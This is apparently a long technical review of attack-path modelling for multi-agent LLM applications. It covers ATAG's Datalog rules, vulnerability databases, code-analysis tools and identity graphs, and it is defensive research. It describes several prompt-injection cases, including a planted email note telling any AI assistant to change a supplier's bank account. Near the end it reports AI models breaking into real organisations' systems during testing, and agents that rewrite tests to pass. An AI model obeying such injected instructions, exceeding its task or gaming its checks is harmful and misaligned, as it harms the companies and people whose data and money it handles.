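The last argument of `hacl` and `dataFlow` names the channel. In the email responder, an orchestrator assigns tasks to the other agents through short-term memory, and each of those agents passes its output to the next one as input. The choice of channel doesn't affect the graph, because every published rule accepts any channel. Memory is only a label on the link between two agents, so if several agents share a memory, somebody has to list each pair that can exchange data through it.

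Recording a missing safeguard as a fact avoids the problems that "not" causes in Datalog. But it also means an agent counts as protected unless somebody reports the safeguard missing. An analyst who forgets a `missingGuardrail` fact will get a graph that makes the agent look safer than it is.

ATAG reuses the predicate names `hacl` and `vulExists` from MulVAL's 2006 rules, with the same number of arguments but different meanings. For example, the first argument of `vulExists` is a machine in MulVAL and a language model in ATAG. A logic engine would treat both versions as the same predicate, so a company that loaded both sets of rules would have to make sure that no agent or model shared a name with a machine.

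MulVAL derives what an attacker can do, such as run code on the web server, whereas ATAG derives a property of an agent, such as `vulnerableToPromptInjection(citySelection)`, without specifying who could exploit it or from where. None of ATAG's published rules derives that an attacker can run code on a machine, so an attack path cannot continue from a deceived agent to the servers around it.

### Three conclusions about a trip planner

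The trip planner's three agents work in sequence. The city selection agent reads the user's request and picks out the destination, dates and interests. The travel research agent searches the web for hotels, restaurants and sights, and the itinerary agent turns the results into a plan. In the published attack, an instruction added to the request sends the research agent to a malicious website. Hidden text on the site recommends a place the attacker chose, and the finished itinerary includes it.

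MulVAL first derives that the city selection agent is vulnerable to prompt injection. It derives this from four facts: the agent takes the application's input, it runs on GPT-4o-mini, that model has a known weakness to injected links, and nothing filters the input.

The next conclusion is excessive agency, which means that an agent does more than its task calls for. The rule reads as follows.

| Datalog | English |
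|---|---|
| `vulnerableToExcessiveAgency(Agent) :-` | An agent is vulnerable to excessive agency if |
| `vulnerableToPromptInjection(PrevAgent),` | another agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, |
| `hacl(PrevAgent, Agent, _DataType, _CommunicationChannel),` | that agent can pass data directly to this one, |
| `vulExists(LLM, 'Malicious_External_Interaction', 'LLM_Jailbreak', _Impact, _Severity),` | some model has a known weakness to malicious contact with outside systems, |
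| `llmEngine(Agent, LLM),` | this agent runs on that model, |
| `externalInteraction(Agent, 'internet', _Target, _DataType).` | and it can reach the internet. |

The research agent meets all these conditions. The last rule then derives that the itinerary agent is vulnerable to misinformation, because it delivers the application's output, receives data from an agent with excessive agency, and runs on a model with a known weakness to deliberately misleading content.

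The graph has twelve primitive facts, three derivations and three derived facts. It contains no alternatives, so removing any one of the twelve primitive facts would remove the attack. For example, if the company gave the city selection agent an input filter, none of the three derived facts would remain.

That would understate the risk, because the research agent would still read web pages written by strangers, which could contain instructions even if the user's request was harmless. Under the published rules, the research agent is at risk only after someone has deceived the agent before it. The input includes a fact about data coming back from the internet, but no rule uses it. Marking the research agent as an input agent would not help, because the rule for excessive agency would then require the itinerary agent to reach the internet, which it can't do.

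In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) tested attacks on a system of six agents that analyses financial documents. Attacks through the user's input succeeded 19 percent of the time, and attacks through documents and other tool output succeeded 43 percent of the time. The trip planner's graph starts from the user's input, so it leaves out the kind of attack that succeeded more often in their system.

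The facts as printed would not produce the published graph. The research agent is `travelResearch` in some facts and `travelRsrch` in others, and the itinerary agent's name is shortened inconsistently too. Datalog treats each spelling as a different agent, so the derivation would stop after the first conclusion. The names were probably shortened to fit the column, since the published graph has all three conclusions. But when people write the facts by hand, an inconsistent spelling can easily leave an attack out of the graph.

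### An email responder attacked in two stages

Besides the orchestrator, the email responder has agents that fetch messages, sort them into categories, rank them by urgency, and write and send replies. The published attack has two stages, both using prompt injection through incoming mail. The attacker first gets the application to disclose its agents' instructions, then uses them to extract confidential information from the mailbox. The agent that writes replies sends the information out, using permissions it needs for its ordinary work.

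MulVAL derives six conclusions. The orchestrator is vulnerable to prompt injection, and the fetching agent is vulnerable to retrieving malicious mail. The categorising agent is vulnerable to pressure and to miscategorising a message. The drafting agent is vulnerable to leaking its instructions and leaking data.

These rules follow the researchers' attack closely. As printed, the rule for a data leak also requires the drafting agent to be vulnerable to leaking its instructions. An attacker who guessed how the application worked could skip that step, just as an intruder in Sheyner and Wing's example could skip the port scan. If the company stopped its agents from disclosing their instructions, the graph would no longer show a data leak, even though an attacker might still cause one.

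The graph's starting point is also questionable. It is the orchestrator, because that agent takes the user's request, but the outsider's text arrives in the mailbox. A filter on the orchestrator's input would remove every conclusion from the graph, but it would protect the application only if it also checked the fetched mail before the other agents read it.

### A database of model weaknesses

The `vulExists` facts come from the LLM Vulnerability Database, which Gandhi and colleagues created for this purpose. When they released the preprint, the database had 44 records covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and from attacks they carried out themselves.

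*LLM Vulnerability Database Schema*, the page that accompanies the database, lists 13 fields for each record, including the attack, the model version, the tools the model could use and with what permissions, the attack success rate and a severity score. Each record also classifies the attack using two public references, the security foundation OWASP's list of the ten main risks for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS has since added its first 14 techniques and subtechniques aimed at agents, according to Zenity, a security company that worked on them.

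One record covers an attack on a model that looks up information in a collection of documents. The attacker plants a single harmful file in the collection, and a particular phrase in a user's question triggers it. The record gives a success rate of 64 percent on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Another record covers the disclosure of an agent's instructions in the email responder but gives no success rate.

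The database has too few records for its purpose. The two case studies rely on seven different weaknesses of GPT-4o-mini. If each has its own record, the other 36 model versions share 37 records, so at most one of them has more than one. The trip planner's path needs three different weaknesses. If the company moved all three agents to any other model in the database, the path would disappear from the graph, but only because nobody had entered the other attacks for that model.

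The researchers planned to expand the database and invited others to submit records. By March 2026, its public repository had 14 saved changes and no formal releases, and it still listed the same three papers. The *LLM Security Database*, a collection of research findings from the company Promptfoo, is much larger, with 985 entries and 1,119 models, but not all of its entries are attacks. One is about how to stop models from refusing harmless requests.

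### Model weaknesses and software flaws

A CVE entry usually describes a defect in code, and every unpatched copy of the affected version has that defect. An exploit may fail on some machines, as Sammartino and Pasquini found in their repeated trials, but a scanner can often detect the flaw by checking the program's version. A record that GPT-4o-mini is vulnerable to an attack summarises an experiment in which certain prompts worked, in a particular setting, on some share of the attempts.

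An attack's success depends heavily on the prompt. Paul and Nandy tried 14 types of attack with 50 prompts each, and rewrote prompts that failed in early rounds to get around the agent's instructions. For each type, they reported the highest success rate among the three models they tested. These rates ranged from 16 percent for changing the task through user input to 48 percent for instructions in retrieved documents, but they do not show how any one model performed across all the attacks. Paul and Nandy also cite a review of 78 studies, which found that attackers who adapted to a particular defence succeeded more than 85 percent of the time against the best defences.

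The effect of an attack also depends on the application, since the same model can have harmless tools in one and access to a mailbox in another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, warns that tests with a single exchange can miss attacks that take effect only later, or only with certain permissions or tool settings. ATAG's database has fields for the model's tools and permissions, but the `vulExists` fact omits them. The database also identifies each record by its attack, technique and model version, so it cannot store two results of the same attack on the same model with different tools.

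Even an attack that usually fails can become likely if the attacker can repeat it. If each attempt works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt had a 16 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would give an 83 percent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a prompt that fails once may keep failing. But an outsider who can send an agent unlimited emails can try many times.

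Safeguards also lower the success rate of attacks, but not necessarily to zero. Paul and Nandy checked messages at the boundary of every agent for hidden instructions and unexpected formats. These checks reduced the success rate of attacks through user input from 19 to 8.4 percent, and of attacks through tool output from 43 to 9.5 percent. Attacks through messages between agents still succeeded 31 percent of the time. Under ATAG's rules, however, an agent with input sanitisation is no longer vulnerable to prompt injection.

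Paul and Nandy report that three further defences reduced the overall attack success rate from 31.2 percent to 4.2 percent, although their rates for each type of attack average only about 3.2 percent. At either rate the attack still sometimes succeeds, so removing it from the graph would produce a false negative.

One defence of the true-or-false facts is that an attack graph shows possible attacks, not likely ones. On this reading, a record of a successful attack is useful, but a missing record means little, because perhaps nobody has tried the attack on that model. In Datalog, however, the rule fails whenever the fact is missing, whether the model is untested or has resisted thousands of attempts.

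ATAG looks up the success rate again when it calculates risk scores, but by then MulVAL has already computed which paths exist. A weakness with a success rate of 5 percent therefore produces the same graph as one with a success rate of 95 percent.

### What two small applications can prove

The ATAG case studies show that Datalog can express attacks that pass through several agents, which was not obvious beforehand. Gandhi and colleagues also conclude that the studies validate ATAG's ability to model real threats, because it captured all the weaknesses and attack paths they demonstrated. However, they had designed the attacks, written the rules to describe them, and supplied the facts that the rules require, so MulVAL would miss an attack only if somebody had made a mistake in the encoding.

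The tests do not measure false negatives, because nobody tried an attack that the people who wrote the rules had not already seen. The rules cover one route through each application, but other researchers have described many more types of attack. The largest group in *Agents of Chaos*, 70 attacks or about a quarter of those reviewed, targets tools and the actions that agents take through them. ATAG has a fact for contact with outside systems, but none for individual tools or what each is allowed to do.

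False positives are also unmeasured. To find them, the researchers would have had to take applications for which the rules predict an attack and try that attack. A rule that classifies an agent as vulnerable because of its model and a missing filter would apply to many applications, including some in which the agent's instructions or other safeguards would stop the attack.

The test has the same weakness as the one by Hou and colleagues, who based their rules on the attacks they reconstructed. Stevanovic and Wachter ran a harder test by trying their own MulVAL rules on puzzles that other people had designed. They describe ATAG as "related but different" and did not test it. Xu and colleagues list ATAG as an extension of MulVAL in their survey, but they did not apply it to another system either.

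### Graphs taken from the agents' own code

Two alternative methods, neither of which uses MulVAL, address some of these gaps by reading the source code of agent applications. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) extracts facts similar to ATAG's, such as which model and tools an agent has, which other agents it can hand work to, and whether a person must approve a tool's use. Its program recognises 143 constructs from five agent frameworks, so people do not have to write these facts by hand. It also gives each shared memory its own node. If one agent writes to a memory and another reads from it, the graph connects them without anybody having to list the pair.

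The program reports a route as a risk if text from a prompt can reach an agent, the agent can call a sensitive tool, and the text could influence what the agent sends to the tool. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 projects from the code-sharing site GitHub and found 4,357 such routes in 238 of them (4.4 percent). The most common danger was that an agent could send something out of the application. The graph includes everything the code allows, regardless of what the model would do, so it can contain routes no agent ever takes.

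*ACaM* (Santra, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) also examines the code, because an agent chooses a tool by its description, which may leave out something the tool does. Two tools that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. In the paper's example, a news tool stores its access token in shared memory, and a second tool sends the contents of that memory to a server that saves the user's preferences, so the token reaches a server that doesn't need it. The paper's program finds such routes by tracing data through the code. It uses a language model only for judgements that can't be made from the code's structure, and the model's output cannot override a fact established from the code.

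Their evidence is stronger than ATAG's because part of it comes from agents they did not build or alter. In 43 agents from GitHub with about six tools each, the program found 123 paths that could let an attacker run code or obtain passwords and other secrets. The researchers checked each path in the code by hand. They also built working exploits for ten findings across nine agents, including some less severe ones.

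Santra and colleagues measured accuracy on a smaller set of 24 agents they had labelled by hand. The program's precision was 98.0 percent and its recall 99.1 percent, averaged over the possible values of 19 properties, such as whether a tool can run code. These scores are for properties of components, not whole attack paths. Fourteen of the 24 agents were altered versions in which the researchers had hidden a leak.

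Two agents accounted for 85 percent of the paths that a separate AI checker rejected. The largest cause of these false positives was that the program treated internal files as a way for outsiders to inject instructions, even though normally only the developers could change those files. Whether such a path is a false positive depends on whether the attacker can write to the file.

Neither method needs a database of model weaknesses. Santra and colleagues assume that any untrusted text an agent reads could act as an instruction, whichever model the agent runs on. This avoids treating an untested model as safe, but it produces many findings. Of the roughly 1,900 paths that passed the checks, 1,692 involved indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives through content the agent reads. A company would still need a way to tell which findings matter most.

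Both methods also need the source code. Wang and colleagues exclude finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, as well as agents built with little or no programming. Someone could describe such an agent using ATAG's facts if they knew which model it runs on, what it connects to and which safeguards it lacks.

Attack trees are another option for these products. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the harm an attack could do to what a company wants to protect, then uses trees to estimate how likely each harm is. It applies this method to a personal assistant built with OpenClaw and calculates how much network restrictions and narrower permissions would reduce the risk from a successful injection. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) adds defences to the trees and applies them to a healthcare system. It treats the language model as one component alongside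 the web application, users and external tools, so a single path can combine an ordinary software flaw with manipulation of the model.

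## Connecting agents to company accounts and permissions

ATAG's graph of the trip planner ends when the last agent delivers a false recommendation. In a company, the agents would also have access to mailboxes, files and cloud services, and an intruder who deceived an agent could use its access to continue the attack. A graph that follows such an attack has to include the accounts that agents use and the permissions of those accounts.

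Some agents have their own accounts, while others use the credentials of the employee who built them or share a key with other programs. *AI Identity* (2026) cites figures showing that 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as independent identities and 45.6 percent run them on shared API keys, secret codes that let a program use an online service. Anyone who has a shared key can use it, so the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, 2026).

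An agent can also give people access that they don't have. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) describes an agent that helps developers across a company and uses company-wide credentials. A developer who cannot open a code repository can ask the agent to fetch its contents, and so can an intruder who has taken over the developer's account. The attack needs no software flaw, because every system works as configured. One remedy is an "on-behalf-of" token, which limits the agent to the access of the person making the request. Goel warns that such tokens can complicate the agent's work when that person's access is narrow.

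### Accounts and permissions as a graph

Security teams already use graphs to find such routes between human accounts. Ngo's doctoral thesis, *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), explains how this works for Active Directory, the Microsoft service that most large companies use to manage accounts and access on Windows networks. The nodes are users, computers, groups and other directory objects. A link from one node to another means that an attacker who controls the first can move on to the second. These are some common types of link:

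| Link | What it means |
|---|---|
| `MemberOf` | An account belongs to a group and has the group's permissions |
| `AdminTo` | An account has administrator rights on a computer |
| `ForceChangePassword` | An account may reset another account's password |
| `HasSession` | A user is signed in on a computer |

The last link matters because Windows can keep a user's password, or a scrambled form of it, in the computer's memory after sign-in. If an administrator who controls the whole network signs in to an office computer, an intruder with administrator rights on that computer can take the credentials from memory and use the network administrator's account. The path follows an `AdminTo` link to the computer and then a `HasSession` link to the network administrator. A scan for software flaws would not find this path because it is an identity attack path, which consists of accounts, credentials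 and permissions.

Ngo traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, who called it the "identity snowball attack". BloodHound, a program that draws the graph from directory data, later made the method common in industry.

BloodHound finds paths by graph search, not by MulVAL's rules. It starts at one node and follows links until it reaches the target. In a MulVAL graph, one attack step can depend on several facts at once, such as a running program, a flaw in it and an open port. In an identity graph, a single link is enough for the attacker to take the next step, so the software that collects the data has to check any further conditions before it adds the link.

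Real graphs of this kind often have hundreds of thousands of nodes and millions of links, and they change whenever somebody signs in or out. Microsoft advises companies to keep their most powerful accounts in a separate tier that no ordinary account can reach, but Ngo cites a report that about 70 percent of users in the networks surveyed had at least one path into that tier.

### Microsoft's agents in BloodHound

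In July 2026, the security company SpecterOps extended its commercial product, BloodHound Enterprise, to agents that run on Microsoft's cloud services and use Entra, Microsoft's identity system. The public description, *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026), was written by the company's head of research and development and reports no test of how many of the attack paths identified could be used by an attacker.

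One of the main new links, `AZAgent_ActsAs`, connects an agent to the identity it uses when it contacts other services. In Shamir's example, an employee with few permissions may use an agent built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents. The colleague who made it set it up to work with the maker's own credentials, and the maker has access to sensitive resources in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The path is

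employee → agent → maker → Azure resource.

The employee is supposed to use the agent, the maker chose the connection on purpose, and the maker needs the Azure resource for work. The employee has no permission for the resource but can still reach it through the agent, because Azure checks the maker's permissions.

If the agent does not require users to sign in, an attack path can start with anyone who has its web address. A colleague with permission to edit the agent can do more than one who can only use it, because an editor can change the agent's instructions while it continues to run under its maker's identity.

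A path can also pass through several identities. An agent can start an automated task in Power Automate, another Microsoft service, and that task can start a second one that uses its own stored connections. Access may then no longer depend on the permissions of the person who made the request. The graph also contains "blueprints", which can each control several agent identities, so an intruder who takes over one blueprint may get all the identities it controls. Because BloodHound connects these identities to accounts already in its graph, a path can continue from an agent into the rest of the company's cloud.

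SpecterOps adds an `AZAgent_ActsAs` link only after confirming that the agent does not use the credentials of the person making the request. It leaves out some other relationships, such as connections shared between users, until it can collect and check them reliably. This keeps guesses out of the graph, but the graph would not show an attack through a shared connection.

The graph could also overstate what an attacker can do. A path through the maker's account can continue to everything the maker can reach, but the agent can do only what its tools allow. If the agent can only search one folder, an employee who uses it may have no way to reach the maker's Azure resources.

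### How three acceptable permissions leak private data

Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, summarises an attack on an agent connected to GitHub. The agent could do three things, and each has an ordinary use:

- It could read the issues in a public repository, which are problem reports and requests that outsiders can post.
- It could read the company's private repositories, because its access token covered all of them.
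- It could open a pull request in the public repository, which is a proposed change that anyone can read.

The attacker posted an issue that told the agent to copy data from the private repositories into a public pull request. The agent read the issue, fetched the data with its token and published it. GitHub accepted each action because the token allowed it. Removing any one of the three permissions would have blocked this route. Alhindi suggests separating the first two, because an agent that reads public issues does not need to reach private code.

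*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent is allowed to read confidential documents and to email outsiders. A system that checks each request separately will approve both. Muruaga's system records what the agent has already done and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. It protects only against combinations that someone has specified. The evaluation used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants instructions in the data an agent reads. To test the worst case, Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly, as though the model had already obeyed. The success rate of attacks that send data out fell from between 75 and 100 percent to zero in all four of the benchmark's settings. The share of legitimate work completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

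Surapani and colleagues explain why a graph of permissions alone would not be enough to judge the GitHub case. They separate two graphs that people often mix up. The authority graph records who has authority and who passed it to whom, from the user and the company through the agents to the tools. The content graph records where content came from and where it can go. In the GitHub case, the authority graph shows that the agent's access to the private repositories is legitimate, while the content graph shows that a stranger's text reached the agent and that the agent's output reached the public. The danger is visible only when somebody compares the two graphs, unless the agent misuses its access unprompted, which requires only the authority it already has.

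Their work reviews 89 sources and does not test the two graphs. It also raises a problem that neither graph solves by itself. An assistant that combines a calendar, location data, email and contacts may work out something private that none of the four contains. The review lists limits on such combinations among the main unsolved problems in controlling what agents may do.

### Permissions spread over several agents

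The GitHub agent had all three permissions itself, but a company can divide them among several agents and still have the same problem. Alhindi built a team of five agents that processes a small firm's invoices and checked it against Meta's "Rule of Two". Under this rule of thumb, a single agent should not have all three of input from untrusted sources, access to private data, and the power to change something or send something out.

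Only the email agent reads messages from outsiders, and it can do nothing else. The other four can see private records and take actions such as approving a payment, but none of them reads email. Each agent therefore keeps the rule. To check the whole team, Alhindi built a graph in which the nodes are agents. There is a link from one agent to another if the first can send text to the second, or can write to a tool that the second reads. The team breaks the rule if

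some agent in R(U) ∩ R(P) can act,

where R(U) is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach and R(P) is the set that private data can reach. Text from an email can pass from the email agent to the invoice agent and on to the coordinator. It can also reach the approval and payment agents through a ledger that they share with the invoice agent. These four agents therefore break the rule as members of the team, although each keeps it on its own. Only the email agent still keeps it.

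Alhindi then tested the prediction with an email that appeared to come from a real supplier and contained a note telling any AI assistant to change the supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the note reached the coordinator 23 times, and the coordinator changed the account 7 times. The attacker received no money because the team had approved each invoice with the old account details before the change, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

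The repair replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier from each message. No model read the rest of the email, and in another 40 runs the note never reached an agent. The experiment confirmed the danger the graph predicted, but it used one model, one team and one malicious email, so its rates may not apply elsewhere.

Alhindi draws the graph's links from an unusually reliable source, the specification that the agents' operating system kernel enforces. A missing link therefore means that an agent has no such channel. The kernel, seL4, is small and has mathematically proven security properties, although the proofs do not cover the prototype's configuration. BloodHound, by contrast, has to collect its facts from several cloud services, and some of those facts are not available.

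Even perfect information about permissions leaves some attacks undetected. In a separate test on AgentDojo, Alhindi gave each agent only the functions its task required, which reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 48 to 7 percent. Every attack that still worked used functions the task needed. About half used the payment function to send money to the attacker, since permission to pay a bill does not specify whom the agent may pay.

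Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, also uses agents as nodes but requires more before drawing a link. The first agent must be able to write something the second can read, or the two must have a direct channel. A direct channel counts in both directions, because even a reply can contain a harmful instruction. In addition, the resources the two agents can use must be far enough apart in the company. The distance between two different resources is

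d = F × 2^−(2D + 1).

D is the depth of the smallest part of the organisation that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F is a number from 1 to 2 that increases with the resources' sensitivity. In Parisel's example, finance and engineering both belong to a division at depth 1. For highly sensitive resources F is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 2⁻³ = 0.21875. The company chooses the minimum distance for a link, which is 0.21875 in the example.

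The example has ten invented agents and five one-way exchanges between them, four of which become links. In the fifth, an agent that decides on requests writes its answer to a queue that the requesting agent reads. Parisel describes this exchange as genuine, but it gets no link because its greatest distance is only about 0.014. Both resources belong to the same part of the finance department. The minimum distance therefore removes links according to how the company is organised, whether or not one agent could deceive the other, even though a malicious instruction can also do harm within a single department.

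Parisel presents the method as a deliberately cautious way to find arrangements that people should review. Nobody has tested it on a real company, and Parisel leaves it to future work to measure how many of its warnings are correct.

### Whether text influences the model's output

All these graphs assume that text can pass through a model. *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) examines how often it does. Its method, PRISM, looks at programs that insert text into a prompt and then use the model's output. PRISM represents the inserted text and the output as nodes, and links them if the text influences the output.

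A model's code doesn't show how input text influences the output, so PRISM compares the two and assigns one or more of 25 labels. Some labels mean that the model copied the text, summarised it or reduced it to a yes-or-no decision. Four mean that the text had no influence, for example because the model ignored it or refused the request. The researchers labelled 8,119 examples based on real Python programs. Every label indicated no influence in only 7 percent of these examples, so it is usually right to assume that the text in a single call to a model can affect the output.

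For an effect on the output to become an attack, the output must also reach a dangerous operation, such as running a command or changing a database. The researchers had three reviewers judge 353 pairs of an input and such an operation, asking whether an attacker who controlled the input could influence the operation. The answer was yes for 110 pairs. The table compares three ways of predicting the reviewers' answers. Precision is the share of predicted routes that were real, and recall is the share of real routes that the method found. The ranges cover four language models.

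| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Assume that every input gets through | 31.2% | 100% |
| Ask a language model directly | 58.1–69.6% | 39.1–68.2% |
| PRISM's labels, then a language model to trace the code | 69.7–73.5% | 88.2–93.6% |

The paper reports 17 missed routes and 17 false alarms, which does not match these results. In the test with the highest recall, 93.6 percent, PRISM would have missed about 7 of the 110 real routes, and its precision of 72.5 percent implies about 39 false alarms. By either count, PRISM does much better than the other two methods.

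PRISM may work less well against a determined attacker. The researchers based the labels on plausible ordinary inputs, and a model that ignores an ordinary sentence might follow a hostile one. Of the 30 combinations whose input was labeled "Ignored", sometimes with other labels, 4 were real routes. The tests also covered only single calls to a model, while in a company one agent's output often becomes another's input. The researchers leave such chains to future work.

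### Too many paths or too few

The main disagreement is about how much evidence a link needs. A graph that counts every permitted action as a possible attack step fills up with paths that may never work, but one that contains only steps somebody has shown to work will miss real attacks.

*AGENTLENS* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) requires the most evidence before reporting an attack path. Its program draws a graph of an agent's components, finds possible attack paths, runs an attack along each one and reports only the paths where the attack succeeds. The table shows how the published models differ.

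| Model | Nodes | What a link requires | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parisel | Agents | A shared resource or direct channel, and a minimum distance | Invented example |
| Surapani and colleagues | People, companies, agents and tools in one graph, content in the other | Delegated authority, or a route for content | None |
| Alhindi | Agents | A channel that can carry text | 40 runs before the repair and 40 after |
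| Shamir | Accounts, agents, automated tasks and cloud resources | A confirmed permission or setting | None reported |
| PRISM | Inserted text and model output | Observed influence on the output | 353 combinations |
| Lv and colleagues | Components of one agent | A connection in the code, then a successful attack along the whole path | Five agents |

There is good evidence that counting everything produces too many paths. When the PRISM researchers assumed that every input got through, 243 of the 353 predictions were wrong. According to Ngo, even without agents, a scan of a large company's directory typically finds thousands of weaknesses, far more than administrators can fix. Santra and colleagues had the same difficulty with the paths they found in agents' code.

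Testing each possible attack path shortens the list and lets an administrator act on the results without first checking whether the attacks work. Lv and colleagues tried their program on five popular open-source coding agents. Per agent, it found an average of 14 possible paths and confirmed an average of 8.8 vulnerabilities. This took about 40 minutes per agent. On another application, Langflow, it confirmed 11 vulnerabilities, while a program that only reads code found none that could be confirmed.

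But a failed attack does not show that a path is safe. The test message may have been badly written, or the model may have refused it only that time. In Alhindi's experiment, the coordinator changed the supplier's account in 7 of 40 runs, or 17.5 percent. At that rate, the chance of seeing no change in five independent runs is

(1 − 0.175)⁵ ≈ 0.38.

A company that deleted the path from its attack graph after five failed attempts would therefore have a 38 percent chance of deleting a path that works. Asking a language model directly is no safer, since the models in the PRISM study missed between about a third and three fifths of the real paths that way.

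The evidence favours keeping untested paths in the graph and treating a path as more urgent once an attack along it has succeeded. Some repairs work regardless of how often an attack would succeed. When Alhindi replaced the email agent with a simple program, the note could no longer reach the other agents by its original route, so it didn't matter how often the coordinator would have obeyed.

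## Representing an attacker that is an AI agent

Classical attack graphs model the attacker on a human intruder who starts outside the network and works towards a goal. AI agents can be involved in an attack in three ways. An outsider can use agents to break in. An outsider can steer one of the company's own agents, for example with a hidden instruction in an email. Or a company agent can go beyond its task without any outsider's influence.

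Xu and colleagues divide the subject similarly. Their survey covers the use of agents for attack and defence separately from threats to the agents themselves, and it distinguishes between threats that come from an agent's own defects and threats that an outside adversary starts. They add a group for threats that arise while an agent interacts with tools and other agents, so some incidents will not fit neatly into one of the three cases.

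### Outsiders using AI agents

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an advisory released on November 13, describes intrusions carried out with free software called ARTEX. A person sets a goal in ordinary language, and a group of agents does most of the work. ARTEX uses language models from outside providers, and attackers have mostly chosen cheap ones from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer published the software in July for authorised security tests and withdrew it in October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid version are still available.

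According to the FBI, attackers have used ARTEX since at least August against organisations around the world, including in finance, government and healthcare. Some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. In attacks on South Korean financial institutions, the intruders stole the personal information of about 67,000 people.

The advisory also says that an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, which are separate customer areas in a cloud service. That probably overstates the damage, and it is safer to read the figure as the number of tenants the attackers tried to enter. *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group* (Kapko, 2026) quotes Microsoft researchers who describe the attackers reaching those tenants "at 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute". In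 a local news site's reprint of the FBI's text six days after its release, the sentence about the tenants refers to attempted sign-ins (Salina Post, *FBI warning*, 2026).

It is also unclear how much the agents did by themselves. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) quotes Amazon's security chief describing operations that ran "with minimal human intervention". *AI, Scripts, Operator*, security company Huntress's analysis of the ConnectWise attack, accepts Microsoft's view that an AI agent drove the attack, but describes an operator steering scripted tools.

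These cases describe attackers who succeeded, so they can't show how often an attack with ARTEX works. The FBI does mention one intrusion in which security software blocked attempts to spread to the servers that manage a network's accounts.

Another case is an authorised test in which the security startup Cathedral ran AI agents against Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, under a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) summarises the draft report, which the Washington Post had seen. Cathedral said its agents took less than 12 hours to find ways to reach meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. They got in through flaws in business software made by other companies.

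Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including business contacts and some basic account records. It said they had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). By the company's account, the researchers had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours leave out much of the effort.

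The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), reports more of the dispute. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating what the findings meant for national security and of failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible. Both companies have an interest in how people interpret the episode, since Cathedral sells AI security tools and Anthropic has customers to reassure. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. He said the researchers had found a significant problem, that outside applications are a general risk for companies, and that Anthropic could have handled it better.

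If Anthropic's account is right, the attacker failed to get in directly but got in through a supplier's software. An attack graph that covered only Anthropic's own software would have left out that route.

### Company agents steered by an outsider

When an outsider steers a company agent, both take part in the attack. The outsider wants a payment or a confidential file but lacks the access needed to get it. The agent has that access and is trying to do its job. In Alhindi's experiment, the outsider only had to send an email. The outsider may also use agents, for instance to write the message.

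This split is awkward to represent in a graph with a single attacker. *ATAG* does not name an attacker, so an analyst can't tell from its conclusions whether anyone with an email address could start the attack or only an employee could.

### Agents that exceed their task

In July 2026, two AI companies disclosed incidents that had no outside attacker. OpenAI said its models had broken into servers at the AI startup Hugging Face during an evaluation. A week later, Anthropic said its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during testing, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

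Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains how the two incidents differed. Anthropic had told its models they were in a simulated environment with no internet access. The environment was actually connected because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. OpenAI's models, by contrast, had exploited a previously unknown flaw to get internet access.

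Both companies were testing models without the extra safeguards they put on public versions, and neither incident involved an agent doing ordinary work for a company. Anthropic says its models were also acting on false information about where they were. The incidents are evidence that an agent can break into other organisations' systems with no outsider directing it, but they don't show how often a company's mail or accounts agent would do anything similar.

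Tests of how often agents cheat on their tasks do not measure how often they attack. An agent asked to repair a program might instead change the test that checks the repair. If it already had permission to edit both files, it gains no new access, so the change adds no step to an attack graph. Cheating matters in the graph only if the agent reaches something that the company's policy puts off limits.

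The rate is also a poor measure of how easily an outsider could steer the agent, because a model that rarely cheats may still obey a hidden instruction. And it depends on the tasks in the test, which may offer more or fewer chances to cheat than a company's own work.

### Four assumptions about the attacker

A classical attack graph assumes that the attacker starts from a known place, uses known flaws, never loses an ability, and has unlimited time and patience. The table shows how well each assumption fits the three cases.

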